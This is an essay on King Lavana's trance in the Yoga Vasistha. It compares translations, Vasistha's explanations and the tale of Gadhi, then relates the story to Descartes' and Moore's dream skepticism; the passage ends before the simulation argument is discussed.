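# King Lavana's Dream in the Yoga Vasistha, Dream Skepticism and the Simulation Argument

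## The Yoga Vasistha and the story of King Lavana

The Yoga Vasistha is a Sanskrit philosophical poem from medieval Kashmir in which the sage Vasistha teaches the young prince Rama about the mind, the world and liberation. It runs to more than 29,000 verses in six books, and much of the teaching comes as stories. In one, King Lavana sits motionless before his court for less than two hours and in that time lives for sixty years as an outcaste. Afterwards he travels to the hills where he believes he lived and finds a village whose people remember a king who married among them.

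Christopher Key Chapple, a scholar of yoga, summarises the frame story in *Worlds of Dream in the Yogavāsiṣṭha* (2026). The sage Vishvamitra asks Rama's father for the prince's help against marauders who trouble his hermitage. Rama refuses, because he would sooner renounce the world than enter a conflict he did not start. Vasistha comes to court and instructs him through 64 stories. The stories are meant to prepare Rama to act as a prince, so when Vasistha tells him that the world resembles a dream, he is not giving Rama a reason to renounce it.

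### The work and its date

Tradition attributes the poem to Valmiki, the poet of the Ramayana, but nobody knows who wrote it. Scholars date it anywhere from the sixth century to the fourteenth. B. L. Atreya argued in 1935 that it must be older than Shankara, the teacher of Advaita Vedanta (the "non-dual" school of Hindu philosophy), because it does not use Shankara's terms. Surendranath Dasgupta thought the poem dated from roughly Shankara's time.

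Walter Slaje, who has led the modern work on the text, places its earlier form, the Moksopaya ("means to liberation"), in tenth-century Kashmir. Some of the evidence comes from verses in the poem, printed on the University of Halle's Moksopaya project pages, that foretell a king named Yashaskaradeva and a minister, Narasimha, who will recite one of the poem's stories. Yashaskara ruled Kashmir in the tenth century, and Sanskrit prophecies about real kings were usually written after those kings had reigned. The Halle scholars know of no minister named Narasimha from his reign. Someone could have inserted the verses later, but if they are original, a seventh-century date is hard to defend.

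Slaje and Jürgen Hanneder hold that later writers reworked the Moksopaya into the Yoga Vasistha between the eleventh and fourteenth centuries, under the influence of Kashmir's Shaiva schools. T. G. Mainkar argued instead that a short work, now lost, grew by stages into the Yoga Vasistha, which took shape between 1150 and 1250. Chapple thinks the text had reached its present form by about the eleventh century. On any of these accounts, the Yoga Vasistha is "ancient" only in a loose sense. The dispute matters less for the Lavana story, because the Moksopaya already contains it.

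Vasistha's central claim in Book III, on how the world arises, is that the world is of the nature of mind. The Sanskrit is *manomatram jagat*, which Venkatesananda, in *Yoga Vasistha* (1976), translates as "Mind is the whole world". For Vasistha, sky, earth and wind are themselves mind, and eyes come into being because mind sees. Mind in turn is a stirring within an infinite consciousness, Brahman, and the world is no more separate from that consciousness than a bracelet is from its gold. People who think the bracelet is something more than the gold suffer from avidya, or ignorance, which in this poem is an active power that makes the unreal appear real and the real unreal.

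The story of Lavana illustrates one consequence of these ideas. In the preceding chapter, Vasistha tells Rama that the mind can shrink a kalpa, an age of the world, to a moment, and stretch a moment into a kalpa. He makes the same point about distance and size. This account follows Vihari-Lala Mitra's English translation of 1891, which Project Gutenberg reissued in part as *The Yoga-Vasishtha Maharamayana of Valmiki* (2023). Mitra often inserts bracketed remarks on Ovid, Locke, Pope and other subjects, which are not in the Sanskrit.

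### The trance

Lavana, a descendant of the legendary king Harishchandra, rules Uttarapandava, a forested country in the north. He is just and generous, and he has beaten all his enemies. One day a magician in fantastic dress walks into his court, bows, and offers to show him a wonder. He twirls a peacock-feather staff until it throws off a ring of light. A chieftain from Sindh then leads in a superb horse, a present from his master, and the magician invites the king to ride it wherever he likes. Lavana stares at the animal without blinking. Then his eyes close and he stops moving. The attendants let their fly whisks hang, the ministers worry in silence, and nobody can rouse him.

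When Lavana comes round, he trembles, almost falls, and asks where he is and whose court this is. The courtiers are dismayed and a little reproachful, because they expect spells to work on fools, not on a man of his learning. Once he has collected himself, he tells them what happened, and the poem gives his account in his own words.

Lavana says that he mounted the horse and it carried him at great speed into a desert with no trees, birds or water. He crossed it by sunset and came to a forest, where he grabbed some creepers hanging from a tree and let the exhausted horse slip out from under him. He spent the night in a hollow of the tree, and it felt as long as a kalpa. At noon the next day he saw a dark girl in black clothes carrying food and a goblet of water. He begged her for some, but she gave him nothing. He followed her from one wood to another through the afternoon until she told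 him that she was a Chandala, one of a group outside and below the caste order. She said the food was for her father, who was ploughing nearby, but Lavana could have it if he married her.

For a king of his line, eating from a Chandala's hand was pollution, and marrying one was far worse. He agreed at once. He tells his courtiers that only a fool would keep to his family's custom when his life was in danger. She gave him half of the meal.

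The father agreed to the match, and they reached the village by evening. Lavana remembers butchered monkeys and crows, entrails hung up to dry, and children holding scraps of meat with flies on them. His new mother-in-law inspected him with a squint and bloodshot eyes and seemed pleased. The wedding festivities lasted a week, with drums and heavy drinking, and his neighbours renamed him Pushta Pukkasa, the "cherished Chandala".

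He and his wife had two daughters and two sons. He carried firewood, fished, and slept on wet ground in a loincloth full of fleas. Quarrels with his relatives forced the family to move to another man's house. His wife bit and scratched him. He learned to snare deer and birds, and drank the blood of his catch when he was starving. He noticed that he was becoming cruel and that he enjoyed it. At some point he forgot that he had been a king. "I forgot my royalty like a dead man", he says in Mitra's translation. Lavana mentions this almost in passing, but it changes the experience, because from then on he has no other life to compare with this one.

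When Lavana was old, the rains failed. Fire ran through the forest and hot winds blew the ash about. People swallowed stones as if they were cakes, and some tore at corpses so hastily that they bit their own fingers. Lavana left with his wife and children and got as far as a clump of palm trees at the forest's edge. While the others slept, his youngest and favorite son came to him in tears and asked for meat. Lavana said there was none, but the boy kept asking, and at last Lavana told him to cut a slice of his father's flesh and roast it. "Give it then," said the boy. Lavana could not bear this, so he gathered wood and lit a pyre. He was about to throw himself on it when music and shouts of victory woke him in his own hall.

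As Lavana finishes his account, the magician vanishes. The courtiers reason that he was no ordinary conjuror, because a conjuror would have stayed to collect his fee. They conclude that some divine power must have wanted to show the king what the world is like. Vasistha then tells Rama that he was sitting in that court and saw it all. He says the story is not fiction, unlike the nursemaid's tale he had told a little earlier about three princes, two of them unborn and the third not yet conceived.

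### The imagined sacrifice

Rama wants to know who the magician was, and Vasistha answers some chapters later, in 115 and 116 of Mitra's numbering. Before the magician came, Lavana had been thinking about an ancestor who had performed the Rajasuya, the great sacrifice of royal consecration. He decided to perform it too, in his mind. He imagined the materials and the priests, invited the gods, kindled the fire, spent a year in a forest and gave away everything he owned to Brahmins and others. He was awake again by the evening of the same day, although a year had passed in his imagination.

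Vasistha treats the sacrifice as real. Lavana gained its merit but also had to suffer, because everyone who performs the Rajasuya suffers for twelve years afterwards. Indra, the king of the gods, therefore sent a messenger in the form of the magician. In Mitra's version, Indra does this out of compassion, to avert the calamity awaiting Lavana. The retelling in Wisdom Library's *Puranic encyclopaedia* does not mention compassion. There, Indra sends an agent to make the king suffer mentally because he had performed the rite mentally.

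Rama asks what proof there is of this. Vasistha replies that he watched the magician at work, and that when the king asked him for the cause, he reflected and saw it. He therefore witnessed the trance, but his account of its link to the sacrifice rests only on insight. The explanation also assumes the doctrine that the story is meant to illustrate. A few chapters earlier, Vasistha told Rama that whatever a man does with his mind he has actually done. If so, a man can incur a penalty through an imagined sacrifice and discharge it through an imagined life. A listener who doubts the doctrine has no separate reason to accept the explanation.

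The numbers in the story are also inconsistent. The penalty is twelve years, but the outcaste life lasts sixty. Mitra keeps both numbers. The encyclopaedia, as reproduced in the Cologne Digital Sanskrit Dictionaries, avoids the inconsistency by saying that the magician makes the king go through "the woes of twelve years" in a very short time.

### The village

The day after the trance, Lavana decides to look for the places he saw in it. In Mitra's chapter 120, he sets off southward with ministers and attendants, as if on a campaign, and reaches the Vindhya hills in a few days. After wandering for a while, he begins to recognise things in a dark forest, first some hunters and then a smoky hamlet at the edge of the wilderness, where he had been called Pushta Pukkasa. The huts, the fields, the men and women, and the trees stripped by the famine are all the same, and orphans are lying about.

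A group of old women are weeping for their dead, and one of them is Lavana's mother-in-law. She mourns her husband, her daughter, and a young prince, fair as the full moon, who gave up the women of his palace for her daughter and then disappeared. Lavana has someone comfort her and asks who she is. She tells him that the village is Pukkasa-Ghosha and that her daughter had married a king who happened to be passing, a stroke of luck she compares to an ass finding a pot of honey in the forest. They had sons and daughters. Then the drought came, and the people scattered and died.

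The old woman's account matches the king's memory of the place, the people, the marriage, the children and the famine. She even knows that her son-in-law was a king, which fits the trance, since the girl in the forest had addressed him as one. Her account also continues past the end of his. He left his wife asleep under a tree, and her mother now says that she is dead. The two plainly disagree about how happy the marriage was, since the mother-in-law recalls it as blissful and Lavana recalls teeth and nails. Lavana recognizes her, but in Mitra's two chapters she never identifies him as the prince she is grieving for.

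Lavana is speechless with astonishment. In Mitra's chapter 121 he asks one question after another, and the answers increasingly match his dream. He hands out gifts to relieve the villagers, stays a long time, and goes home. The next morning he asks Vasistha in open court how his dream could have come true. Rama, listening to the story, asks the same thing, and Vasistha attributes it to avidya.

### Sixty years or seven

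People who retell the story do not agree about its numbers, nor about how it ends.

| Version | The trance | The outcaste life | The waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit text | two muhurtas, about an hour and a half | sixty years | as he throws himself on the pyre |
| Mitra | a couple of hours | sixty years | as he hastens to throw himself on it |
| Venkatesananda | about an hour | seven years | as he climbs onto it |
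| Chapple, at Embodied Philosophy | two hours | seven years | at the moment of his death |

In the Sanskrit, Lavana's life as an outcaste lasts sixty years. The verse in Wisdom Library's text of Valmiki's *Yoga Vasistha* has *shashtih samah*, "sixty years", each as long as a kalpa. The same verse in Pansikar's *Moksopaya* (2008) opens with different words but has the same number. Chapple probably took his figure of seven years from Venkatesananda's translation, which he quotes elsewhere in his retelling. Venkatesananda's source for the figure is less clear.

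Still, seven years is not unreasonable. A couple with four children, the youngest still small enough to cry for food, sounds as if they have been together for about seven years, and after sixty years the mother-in-law should be long dead. But Lavana's beard has turned white by the time of the famine, and Venkatesananda also has him grow old among the tribe. The poet seems to have added years to give Lavana a lifetime there, without keeping them consistent.

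The king's trance lasts two muhurtas, or about 96 minutes, since a muhurta is about 48 minutes according to the word-by-word notes at Enjoy Learning Sanskrit. Mitra rounds this to a "couple of hours". By the Sanskrit figures, each minute in the hall corresponds to about seven and a half months in the forest.

Lavana does not die on the pyre. In the Sanskrit verse, he is throwing himself on the fire when he starts up from "this throne", and a verse or two later, in Wisdom Library's *Moksopaya*, the sound of instruments and cries of victory wake him fully. The verse does not support Chapple's version, in which he wakes at the moment of death, though that version makes a neater parable of dying and being reborn. Chapple also has Lavana burn himself to provide cooked flesh for his family, whereas in Mitra and in Venkatesananda he first offers his flesh in desperation, then turns to the pyre because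 he can no longer stand the child's suffering.

Lavana most likely never left his throne, and the horse ride was part of his vision. In Venkatesananda's version, the king closes his eyes and sits still, and he jumps on the horse only within the vision. Mitra has him mount the horse in the middle of the court and spend the whole trance in the saddle, from which his attendants later catch him. The Sanskrit supports Venkatesananda. In the verse above, the king starts up from his throne, and in another, at Enjoy Learning Sanskrit, he wakes up trembling "upon his seat". Mitra's translation is also inconsistent, since it mentions the seat two verses before the king falls from the horse.

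### One life inside another

The story contains only two lives, the king's and the outcaste's within it, though a summary can make the nesting sound deeper. It has three tellers. Valmiki relates the conversation in which Vasistha tells Rama about Lavana, and in Vasistha's story Lavana tells his court about the forest. Lavana sleeps many times during his sixty years as an outcaste, but he never dreams of a third life, and he wakes from the trance only once. The imagined sacrifice happens before the trance and is not part of it.

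Book III does contain worlds nested inside one another, in the story of Queen Lila. The goddess Sarasvati explains that the kingdom over which armies have been fighting lies within a room in the palace of another king, Padma, and that Padma's world lies within the house of a dead Brahmin in a hill village. Nothing like this happens to Lavana. Vasistha does teach that the whole waking world is a long dream, and in Book IV he uses Lavana's case to make the point. In one verse he says that the world sits in the mind in the way that the outcaste state came to Lavana through *indrajala*, "Indra's net", the ordinary Sanskrit word for conjuring. But this is a claim about everyone's experience, and no character in the story wakes up from Lavana's court into another world.

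Characters cross between the levels of the story, which complicates the picture. Vasistha, who tells the story, was a guest in the court he describes. The old woman and her neighbours should have disappeared when the king opened his eyes, but they live a few days' journey to the south, where his ministers can see them as well as he can.

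## Was the village real? Explanations in the text and by modern readers

The village turns an odd dream into a puzzle, which comes down to three claims:

- Lavana sat in his hall for the two hours of the trance, as his court saw.
- Lavana lived in the village for years, as its people remember.
- One man cannot do both.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. Lavana's years in the village have to fit inside the two hours of his trance. They could not have come earlier, because he was ruling in the north before the trance and nobody at his court mentions an absence.

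No one in the poem doubts the events at court, which Vasistha himself watched. An explanation therefore has to question either the villagers' memories or the assumption about what one man can do.

### Vasistha's answers

Vasistha begins, in verses 12 to 21 of chapter 121, by listing things that ignorance can do. A distant mountain looks near in a mirror, a sleeper dreams of his own death, and fixed objects seem to move past a passenger in a vehicle. These examples are of limited help in explaining Lavana's visit to the Vindhya hills, because each is an illusion that one person can have in private, and his ministers went with him.

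In Mitra's translation of verse 22, the king's memory of his dream was the "internal cause" that made the village appear to him as an outward scene. On this account Lavana has no independent witnesses, because the villagers also come from his memory. The account drops the claim that he lived among them, but it does not explain what the ministers saw, since they would have to be seeing the king's memory too.

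The Sanskrit points to a different explanation, that Lavana saw events from another king's life. The verse, as Enjoy Learning Sanskrit prints it, concerns something that happened "formerly" to "a certain king" and appeared in Lavana's mind, "whether real or unreal". The site takes this king to be Lavana, but the poet has been naming Lavana for many chapters and has little reason to call him "a certain king" now. In Venkatesananda's version, Lavana sees some prince's marriage to a tribal woman and experiences it as his own. Verse 25 in Wisdom Library's *Moksopaya* favours this reading, since the life of the village appears to Lavana as an earlier story appears to someone in a dream. In Mitra's version, however, the dream comes first and the village conforms to it.

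If Venkatesananda is right, the old woman correctly remembers a king who passed through, married her daughter and disappeared during the famine, but that king was not Lavana. This reading requires us to reject very little of the story, and it explains why she never recognises Lavana as her son-in-law although he is standing in front of her. It is probably the best of the explanations. It still has to explain how the other man's life got into Lavana's mind, including the words "Give it then", which the boy said under the palm trees while the rest of the family slept.

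In verses 23 and 24, Vasistha says that people forget things they have done and remember doing things they only thought about. A fasting man can think of himself as having eaten, and someone who has dreamt of a distant country can feel that he has been there. This explains why Lavana is so sure that he lived in the village, but not why the villagers agree with him, unless their memories are false too.

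Vasistha takes up that possibility in verses 26 and 27. Lavana's vision may have arisen in the villagers' minds as well, or his thoughts may have reached them while theirs reached him. On this explanation, the old woman's memory is false and no king married her daughter, but it is unclear who did. There are orphans in the village, and in Venkatesananda's version Lavana recognises his own children among the destitute. A vision might give a woman a false memory of a son-in-law, but it would not give her grandchildren. Mitra adds in brackets that yoga lets one man read another's mind, but this does not explain how the thoughts are transferred.

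In verse 28 Vasistha compares the agreement to the way poets of distant countries and ages hit on the same phrases. Mitra's own example is the Sanskrit play *Venisamhara* and Pope's *The Rape of the Lock*, whose titles both concern a woman's hair. The example is weak because titles are short and hair is a common subject, so two poets can easily arrive at similar ones. Lavana and the old woman agree about a particular hamlet, a passing king, a marriage, sons and daughters, and a famine. Coincidence could produce any one of these matches, but it is a poor explanation for all of them.

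The explanations also conflict with one another. If another king lived in the village, its people remember real events. If Lavana's vision spread to them, their memories are false, and if the agreement is a coincidence, nothing spread. Vasistha presents these to Rama as alternatives and never tells him which to accept. Verse 26 opens with *athava*, which Enjoy Learning Sanskrit glosses as "or, alternatively". Mitra translates it as "Again", which makes the verse sound like the next step in a single argument, whereas Venkatesananda writes "It is possible" and then "It is also possible".

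Vasistha's own teaching would also allow the answer that Lavana was in both places, but he does not give it. If a deed of the mind is a real deed, as he taught earlier, then Lavana really did spend sixty years in the village while he sat in his hall, and the old woman is right about him. Yet Vasistha treats the king's memory as an error, although he counted the imagined sacrifice as real.

### The village and the palace

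In verses 29 to 31 Vasistha says that in ordinary life our ideas stand in for things, and we know of nothing apart from our idea of it. Lavana had assumed his palace was real and asked whether the village was too, but he knows both only by experiencing them. The village is therefore as real as the palace, and neither is real independently of mind. When Lavana and the old woman agree, their ideas match each other, but there is no village outside all minds that could make them right or wrong.

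This argument has a gap. Nobody can think of a mountain without having an idea of it, but it does not follow that the mountain is an idea. Another of Vasistha's arguments, in verses 33 to 43 of Mitra's translation, would close the gap. He says that two things can be lastingly related only if they are of the same kind. In the physiology he assumes, the tongue can taste because the tongue and the taste are both watery. Consciousness and inert matter have nothing in common, so consciousness could never be related to matter or know it. But we do know things, so the things we know must be consciousness.

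This argument depends on the premise that only like can be related to like. In Venkatesananda's version, Vasistha says this is obvious from everyone's experience, but ordinary experience seems to count against it. Vasistha has just mentioned a drunk man who sees still things move, which looks like matter affecting a mind. He could reply that the drink is consciousness too, but that would assume what he set out to prove.

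A more general objection to Vasistha's treatment of the village is that it would have fitted whatever Lavana found. If the king had found an empty forest, Vasistha could have said that dreams are false. If the villagers had remembered a merchant instead of a king, he could have said that ignorance (avidya) distorts. If avidya can produce either result, no discovery in the Vindhya hills could count against Vasistha's account, so the discovery Lavana did make neither supports the account nor is explained by it.

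The best reply is probably that Vasistha is not offering a hypothesis about the village. Hanneder, in *Dreams and other States of Consciousness in the Mokṣopāya* (2009), distinguishes the work's preliminary instructions from its final ones. In Book IV, for instance, Vasistha explains waking, dream and deep sleep by a life force that moves around the body, although he has been teaching that no external body exists. Hanneder considers this explanation preliminary and thinks insight into reality makes it unnecessary. Soon afterwards, Rama asks how the mind can become impure if nothing external exists, and Vasistha promises to answer when they reach the final position. Hanneder found the answer many thousands of verses later, in the last book, after Rama's enlightenment.

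The answers in chapter 121 look preliminary in the same way. On Hanneder's account, the text's final position is that only consciousness exists and nothing else is a cause, "not even avidyā" (ignorance). Vasistha will therefore withdraw his claim that ignorance produced the village. His explanations are for a student who still thinks there is a village to explain, and they can help that student even if they contradict one another. He has also warned Rama about this kind of question. In Venkatesananda's chapter 119, shortly before Lavana sets out for the hills, Vasistha tells Rama to ask only about what is real, because ignorance vanishes when one enquires into it.

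If, as this reply implies, the doctrine does not predict what Lavana will find, then his finding the village does not support the doctrine. A reader who began the story unconvinced should still be unconvinced at the end. Support for the doctrine has to come from elsewhere, such as the argument about like and like.

### The Brahmin who checked three times

Book V contains a similar story about a Brahmin named Gadhi, who investigates more thoroughly than Lavana. The story was also in the Moksopaya, the earlier form of the work. Steiner (2018) locates it there in chapters 44 to 49 of the fifth book, in *Caste passing*, a message to a mailing list for Indologists.

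In Venkatesananda's version, Gadhi asks the god Vishnu to show him maya, the power of illusion. Some days later he is bathing in a river when he sees himself die and burn on a funeral pyre. He is reborn to an outcaste woman in a place called Bhutamandala, becomes a hunter, marries, and outlives his family. He wanders to the kingdom of Kira, whose king has just died without an heir. The royal elephant, whose job is to find a successor, lifts him onto its back. He rules well for eight years, until an old outcaste recognises him outside the palace and calls him Katanja. The leading citizens decide that only death can cleanse them of his touch and burn themselves. He follows them into the fire and comes to his senses in the river.

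Gadhi attributes this to fatigue. Then a traveller comes to stay, and Gadhi asks why he is so thin. The man says he has been fasting to purify himself after visiting Kira, where he learned that an outcaste had once been king for eight years. This is better evidence than Lavana's, because Gadhi had not gone looking for it. He travels to Bhutamandala, where in Mitra's translation he finds his old house roofless and the skulls he used to drink from full of rainwater. He questions the people there for a month. In Kira the citizens confirm the eight years and add, in Mitra's next chapter, that the outcaste king died about twelve years ago. Gadhi can therefore hardly have been that king, since he had his vision much more recently and was alive as Gadhi at the time.

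Gadhi asks Vishnu how a delusion could leave ruins behind. Vishnu answers that Gadhi imagined the investigation as well. In Mitra's version, Vishnu says that there was no guest, and that Gadhi fell asleep in a mountain cave and dreamt both the places and the people who answered his questions. Gadhi goes back, makes enquiries for six months, and hears the same story. In Mitra's chapter 49, he complains that the words of the great are supposed to dispel delusion, but Vishnu's have increased it. Vishnu then appeals to coincidence, as when a crow flies up just as a fruit falls, or a crowd of drunkards all feel the earth turning at once. Gadhi is still not satisfied. When Vishnu returns again, he says that the outcaste was a real man who lost his family, became king of Kira and died in the fire, and that this man's life entered Gadhi's mind while Gadhi stood in the water.

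Vishnu's answers resemble Vasistha's, but Gadhi hears them one at a time and argues back, which makes the conflict between the answers easy to see. Vishnu begins by denying that there were any people of Kira and ends by telling Gadhi about their king. His last answer, that the visionary experiences somebody else's life, is also the one Venkatesananda finds in Lavana's chapter. This match is a further reason to prefer Venkatesananda's reading of the verse to Mitra's. Vishnu introduces this answer as "the truth" in Mitra's version, but in Venkatesananda's he says only that what Gadhi saw was "possibly true".

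Even then Gadhi is not cured. Vishnu sends him to meditate for ten years, and the meditation frees him. This fits the view that the explanations are provisional. At the end of the story, in Venkatesananda's chapter 50, Vasistha himself calls the illusion extremely difficult to understand and asks how anyone could compare an hour's hallucination with a whole lifetime as a tribesman.

### Modern readings

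Wendy Doniger O'Flaherty's *Dreams, Illusion, and Other Realities* (1984) gives two chapters to tales from the Yoga Vasistha. In a passage that Chapple quotes at Embodied Philosophy, she writes that Indian myths of dreaming "dissolve the line between waking and dreaming reality". Lavana's village fits this description because it first appears in a trance and then turns up on a journey with ministers and baggage. If there is no firm line between waking and dreaming, it is a mistake to ask which of the two the village belongs to.

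Dream Network Journal's *Dreams in India* quotes her as saying that to call the universe maya means that "it is not what it seems to be", and that it is constantly being made. She notes that a single Sanskrit verb can mean both to dream and to create, but she does not conclude that waking life is nothing. Her account may well be right about Indian myth in general, though it is milder than the position Hanneder finds in the Moksopaya, where the world does not have even a limited degree of reality.

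In a passage quoted in Chapple's essay, Sthaneshwar Timalsina, who has studied the poem's influence on the Advaita school that holds that perception is creation, says that the comparison with dreams confirms that appearances are made only of awareness. He does not think it is meant to dismiss them. On this reading, Lavana's waking does not show that the village was fake, since his palace is also made of awareness. Timalsina and Hanneder may differ more in tone than in substance, since both can accept Vasistha's image of the bracelet, in which at least the gold is certainly there. Neither reading explains why the old woman's story matches the king's.

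Chapple, whose essay first appeared in 2020, focuses more on how the visit changes Lavana. After the king comes home in Chapple's retelling, remote tribal people "remain his concern", he governs more inclusively into old age, and everyone loves him for it. Chapple connects this with Rama's training as a prince.

The text supports the beginning of this. The poet gives the bereaved women of the village more than a dozen verses of lament, and in Venkatesananda's version Lavana, "out of compassion", gives the villagers enough to get through the drought. But neither Venkatesananda nor Mitra mentions a new policy towards tribal people or the king's old age in these chapters. Vasistha goes on to draw a lesson about mastering the mind, and he shows no interest in improving the standing of outcastes. In verse 63 of Mitra's chapter, he compares a man who obeys his own fickle mind to a borderer who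 has taken up the customs of outcaste barbarians. In Venkatesananda's version, Lavana is "fully satisfied" with Vasistha's answer.

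## Lavana and dream skepticism

Lavana lived for sixty years in a forest without realising that he was sitting in his own hall. His mistake raises the doubt that anyone else could be similarly mistaken. Dream skepticism is the view that we cannot know we are awake, and so cannot know what our senses seem to tell us about the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, Zhuangzi in China and Plato and Aristotle in Greece all raised the question long ago. The version that philosophers have discussed most dates from 1641. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) recounts that the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes complained at the time that it was not new.

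### The dream argument and the coherence test

The French philosopher Descartes, in *Selections from Meditations*, is sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. He picks this scene because it is so hard to doubt. His eyes sometimes mislead him about small or distant things, but the fire, the paper and his own hands are right in front of him. Only a madman would deny them, he thinks, like the paupers who insist that they are kings. (Lavana in the village was a king who was sure that he was a pauper.) Then he remembers that he also sleeps and dreams. His argument has five steps:

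1. He has often dreamed that he was sitting dressed by the fire when he was lying undressed in bed.
2. Those dreams deceived him at the time.
3. No certain mark distinguishes waking from sleep.
4. He therefore cannot be certain that he is awake now.
5. If he cannot be certain of that, he cannot be certain of anything he believes on the evidence of his senses, even that he has hands.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that no certain mark distinguishes waking from dreaming. Descartes first objects that events in sleep are less distinct than his present experience, then recalls that similar illusions have fooled him before. But being fooled while asleep does not show that he cannot tell when he is awake, just as a drunk man may be sure that he is sober without this showing that a sober man cannot tell. The argument needs the stronger claim that a dream could match his present experience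 in every respect he can check.

Descartes's dream doubt does not extend to arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is awake or dreaming. He also allows that dreams must get their materials from somewhere, just as painters invent a siren by combining parts of real animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that philosophers distinguish two forms of the doubt: that I may be dreaming now, and that I may always have been dreaming. Lavana's trance illustrates only the first, because he discovered his mistake by waking from it. Vasistha's teaching that the waking world is a long dream comes closer to the second.

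Descartes answers his own dream argument at the end of the Sixth Meditation with what philosophers call the coherence test. He says that memory joins waking events to one another and to the rest of life, but never does this for dreams. If a man suddenly appeared and just as suddenly vanished, and Descartes could not see where he came from or went, Descartes would reasonably take him for a phantom. He is sure that he is awake when he can tell where a thing came from, where it is and when he is perceiving it, and can connect it without a break to the rest of his life. He should also check that his senses, memory and understanding do not contradict one another.

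Coherence alone does not make Descartes certain that he is awake. His certainty also depends on God, whose existence he thinks he has proved, and who would not deceive him when all his faculties agree. Without God, passing the coherence test is good evidence that he is awake but not proof, and Hobbes objected that a man could dream of passing it. Lavana cannot rely on a god in this way, because Vasistha says that a god sent the illusion.

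### The test applied to Lavana

During the trance, Lavana passes Descartes' test. He can trace his way from the court to the village, and each event of the following decades grows out of earlier ones. Once he has forgotten that he was a king, he remembers no other life that could conflict with the one in the village. His case is a stronger objection to Descartes than Hobbes's dreamer, who only dreams that his experience is coherent, because Lavana's experience in the forest actually is coherent.

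At first, the waking world does badly on the test. Lavana does not recognise his own court, and the magician vanishes in front of everyone, much like the phantom in the Sixth Meditation, although the magician had walked in. The hall connects with the rest of Lavana's life only when he remembers his reign, and that reign leaves no time when he could have had a wife in the Vindhya hills. The test then gives the ordinary answer, that he was dreaming.

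Lavana's journey undermines that answer. The outcaste life now fits into the waking world in its place, people and events, but not in its time, and Descartes requires both a place and a time. What Lavana senses in the village matches his memory, but he understands that sixty years there do not fit inside two hours on the throne. He can tell from the test that something is wrong, but not which life to reject.

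The conflict over time disappears if Lavana never experienced the sixty years. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested, as a thought experiment, that a dream might be a ready-made memory inserted into the mind on waking, like a cassette. Alfred Maury had proposed something similar in 1861, after a long dream about the French Revolution that ended at the guillotine. He woke to find that the headboard had fallen on his neck. On this theory, Lavana did not experience life in the forest but woke up believing that he had.

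The evidence is against the theory as an account of real dreams. Lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming, can signal to experimenters with prearranged eye movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these signals show dreams unfolding over time, with some dreamed actions taking slightly longer than waking ones. At that rate nobody could dream sixty years in an hour and a half, unless the dream skipped most of those years, as a film does. A ready-made memory also would not explain the old woman.

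Coherence is not a sure mark of waking, since two lives can each be coherent, and even share a landscape, yet be incompatible. Witnesses do not settle the matter either. In Mitra's version, Lavana tells Vasistha that the villagers' answers have removed his doubts. But he had witnesses during the trance too, since a whole hamlet would have sworn that he was Pushta Pukkasa. Anyone who doubts that he is awake has the same reason to doubt the people who vouch for him. In a bracketed remark, Mitra concludes more generally that an error shared by many minds shows how little universal belief is worth.

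Because the case is fictional, it can show at most that a man could pass the test and still be wrong, and only if the story is consistent. The story probably is consistent if Lavana saw another king's life, as in Venkatesananda's version, but it may not be if he was in both places at once. No story can show how often the test fails in practice, and real cases are better evidence for that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with narcolepsy can hold false beliefs from their dreams for days or weeks and act on them, sometimes with legal consequences.

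### Waking as evidence

O'Flaherty points out an asymmetry between dreaming and waking. A man who wrongly believes he is awake can discover his mistake by waking up, but if he is right, he cannot confirm it. Falling asleep would not help, and if he pinches himself or asks his wife, he could be dreaming that too.

Lavana's story illustrates the asymmetry, even though he sets out to check a dream and the check succeeds. He confirms only that there is a village with a history like the one he remembers. He does not confirm that he was awake when he first saw it, and his courtiers know that he was in a trance. Nor does he confirm that he is awake on the journey. When Gadhi makes the same kind of journey, Vishnu tells him that he dreamed the investigation as well. Lavana's story is, however, a counterexample to the assumption that once we have woken up we can dismiss whatever we dreamed. He was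 right to conclude that he had been in a trance, but the village still existed.

In the Taoist tale of Zhuangzi's butterfly, a man dreams that he is a butterfly, wakes up, and asks whether he is now a butterfly dreaming that he is a man. Unlike Lavana, he has nowhere to go to check his dream, and nobody else saw the butterfly, so he has no outside evidence either way.

Chapple mentions the tale alongside a remark by the philosopher Arindam Chakrabarti. If we could return to the same dream again and again, Chakrabarti says, its continuity would make it waking life, and waking life would become the dream. By this coherence test, sixty unbroken years in a forest could reasonably count as real, and the waking world as the dream. But Lavana takes for granted that he was dreaming. He asks Vasistha how his dream could have come true, rather than asking, as Zhuangzi does, which life is the dream.

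### A true dream

In *Proof of an External World*, the English philosopher Moore (1962) maintained that he knew he had two hands although he could not prove that he was awake. In a lecture called "Certainty", he tells of a Duke of Devonshire who dreamed that he was speaking in the House of Lords and woke up to find that he was. The Duke's belief while asleep was true, but it was not knowledge, since he could have had the same dream at home in bed.

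The Duke's dream is a closer parallel to Lavana's than the butterfly dream is. If Lavana saw another king's life, much of what he believed in the trance was true, though he was wrong about who the king was. He did not know any of this while he sat on his throne, and learned it later by going to the village and asking. The parallel is imperfect because the Duke's dream was true by luck, while Lavana's matches the village in too much detail for luck. If some process reliably carried other people's lives into his mind, a philosopher who defines knowledge by reliability might say that he knew about the village all along. Moore would probably disagree, since he thinks that a man who dreams he is standing up does not know that he is standing, even if he is.

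Moore also reverses the skeptic's argument. He accepts that if he does not know he is awake, he does not know he is standing up. But then, if he knows he is standing up, he knows he is awake, so the skeptic needs a reason to start from the premise that Moore does not know he is awake. The usual reason is that people have had dreams very like waking experience. Moore replies that a skeptic who says this is claiming to know that dreams have occurred, which he could not know if, for all he knows, he is dreaming now.

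Moore concedes that a dream could match everything he now senses. He doubts that it could match everything he remembers as well, and admits that if it could, he would not know for certain that he was awake. Lavana's trance seems to be an example, since he has vivid experiences and years of memories to go with them. The story is weak evidence that such a dream is possible, because people can follow a story without noticing that it contradicts itself. Moore is also asking about his own experiences and memories, not Lavana's. Still, his only ground for suspecting that the idea of such a dream is contradictory is that this seems very likely to him.

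### Shared experience without objects

Descartes and Moore each worry about a single dreamer. Indian philosophers also debated whether many people could have the same experience of something that is not there.

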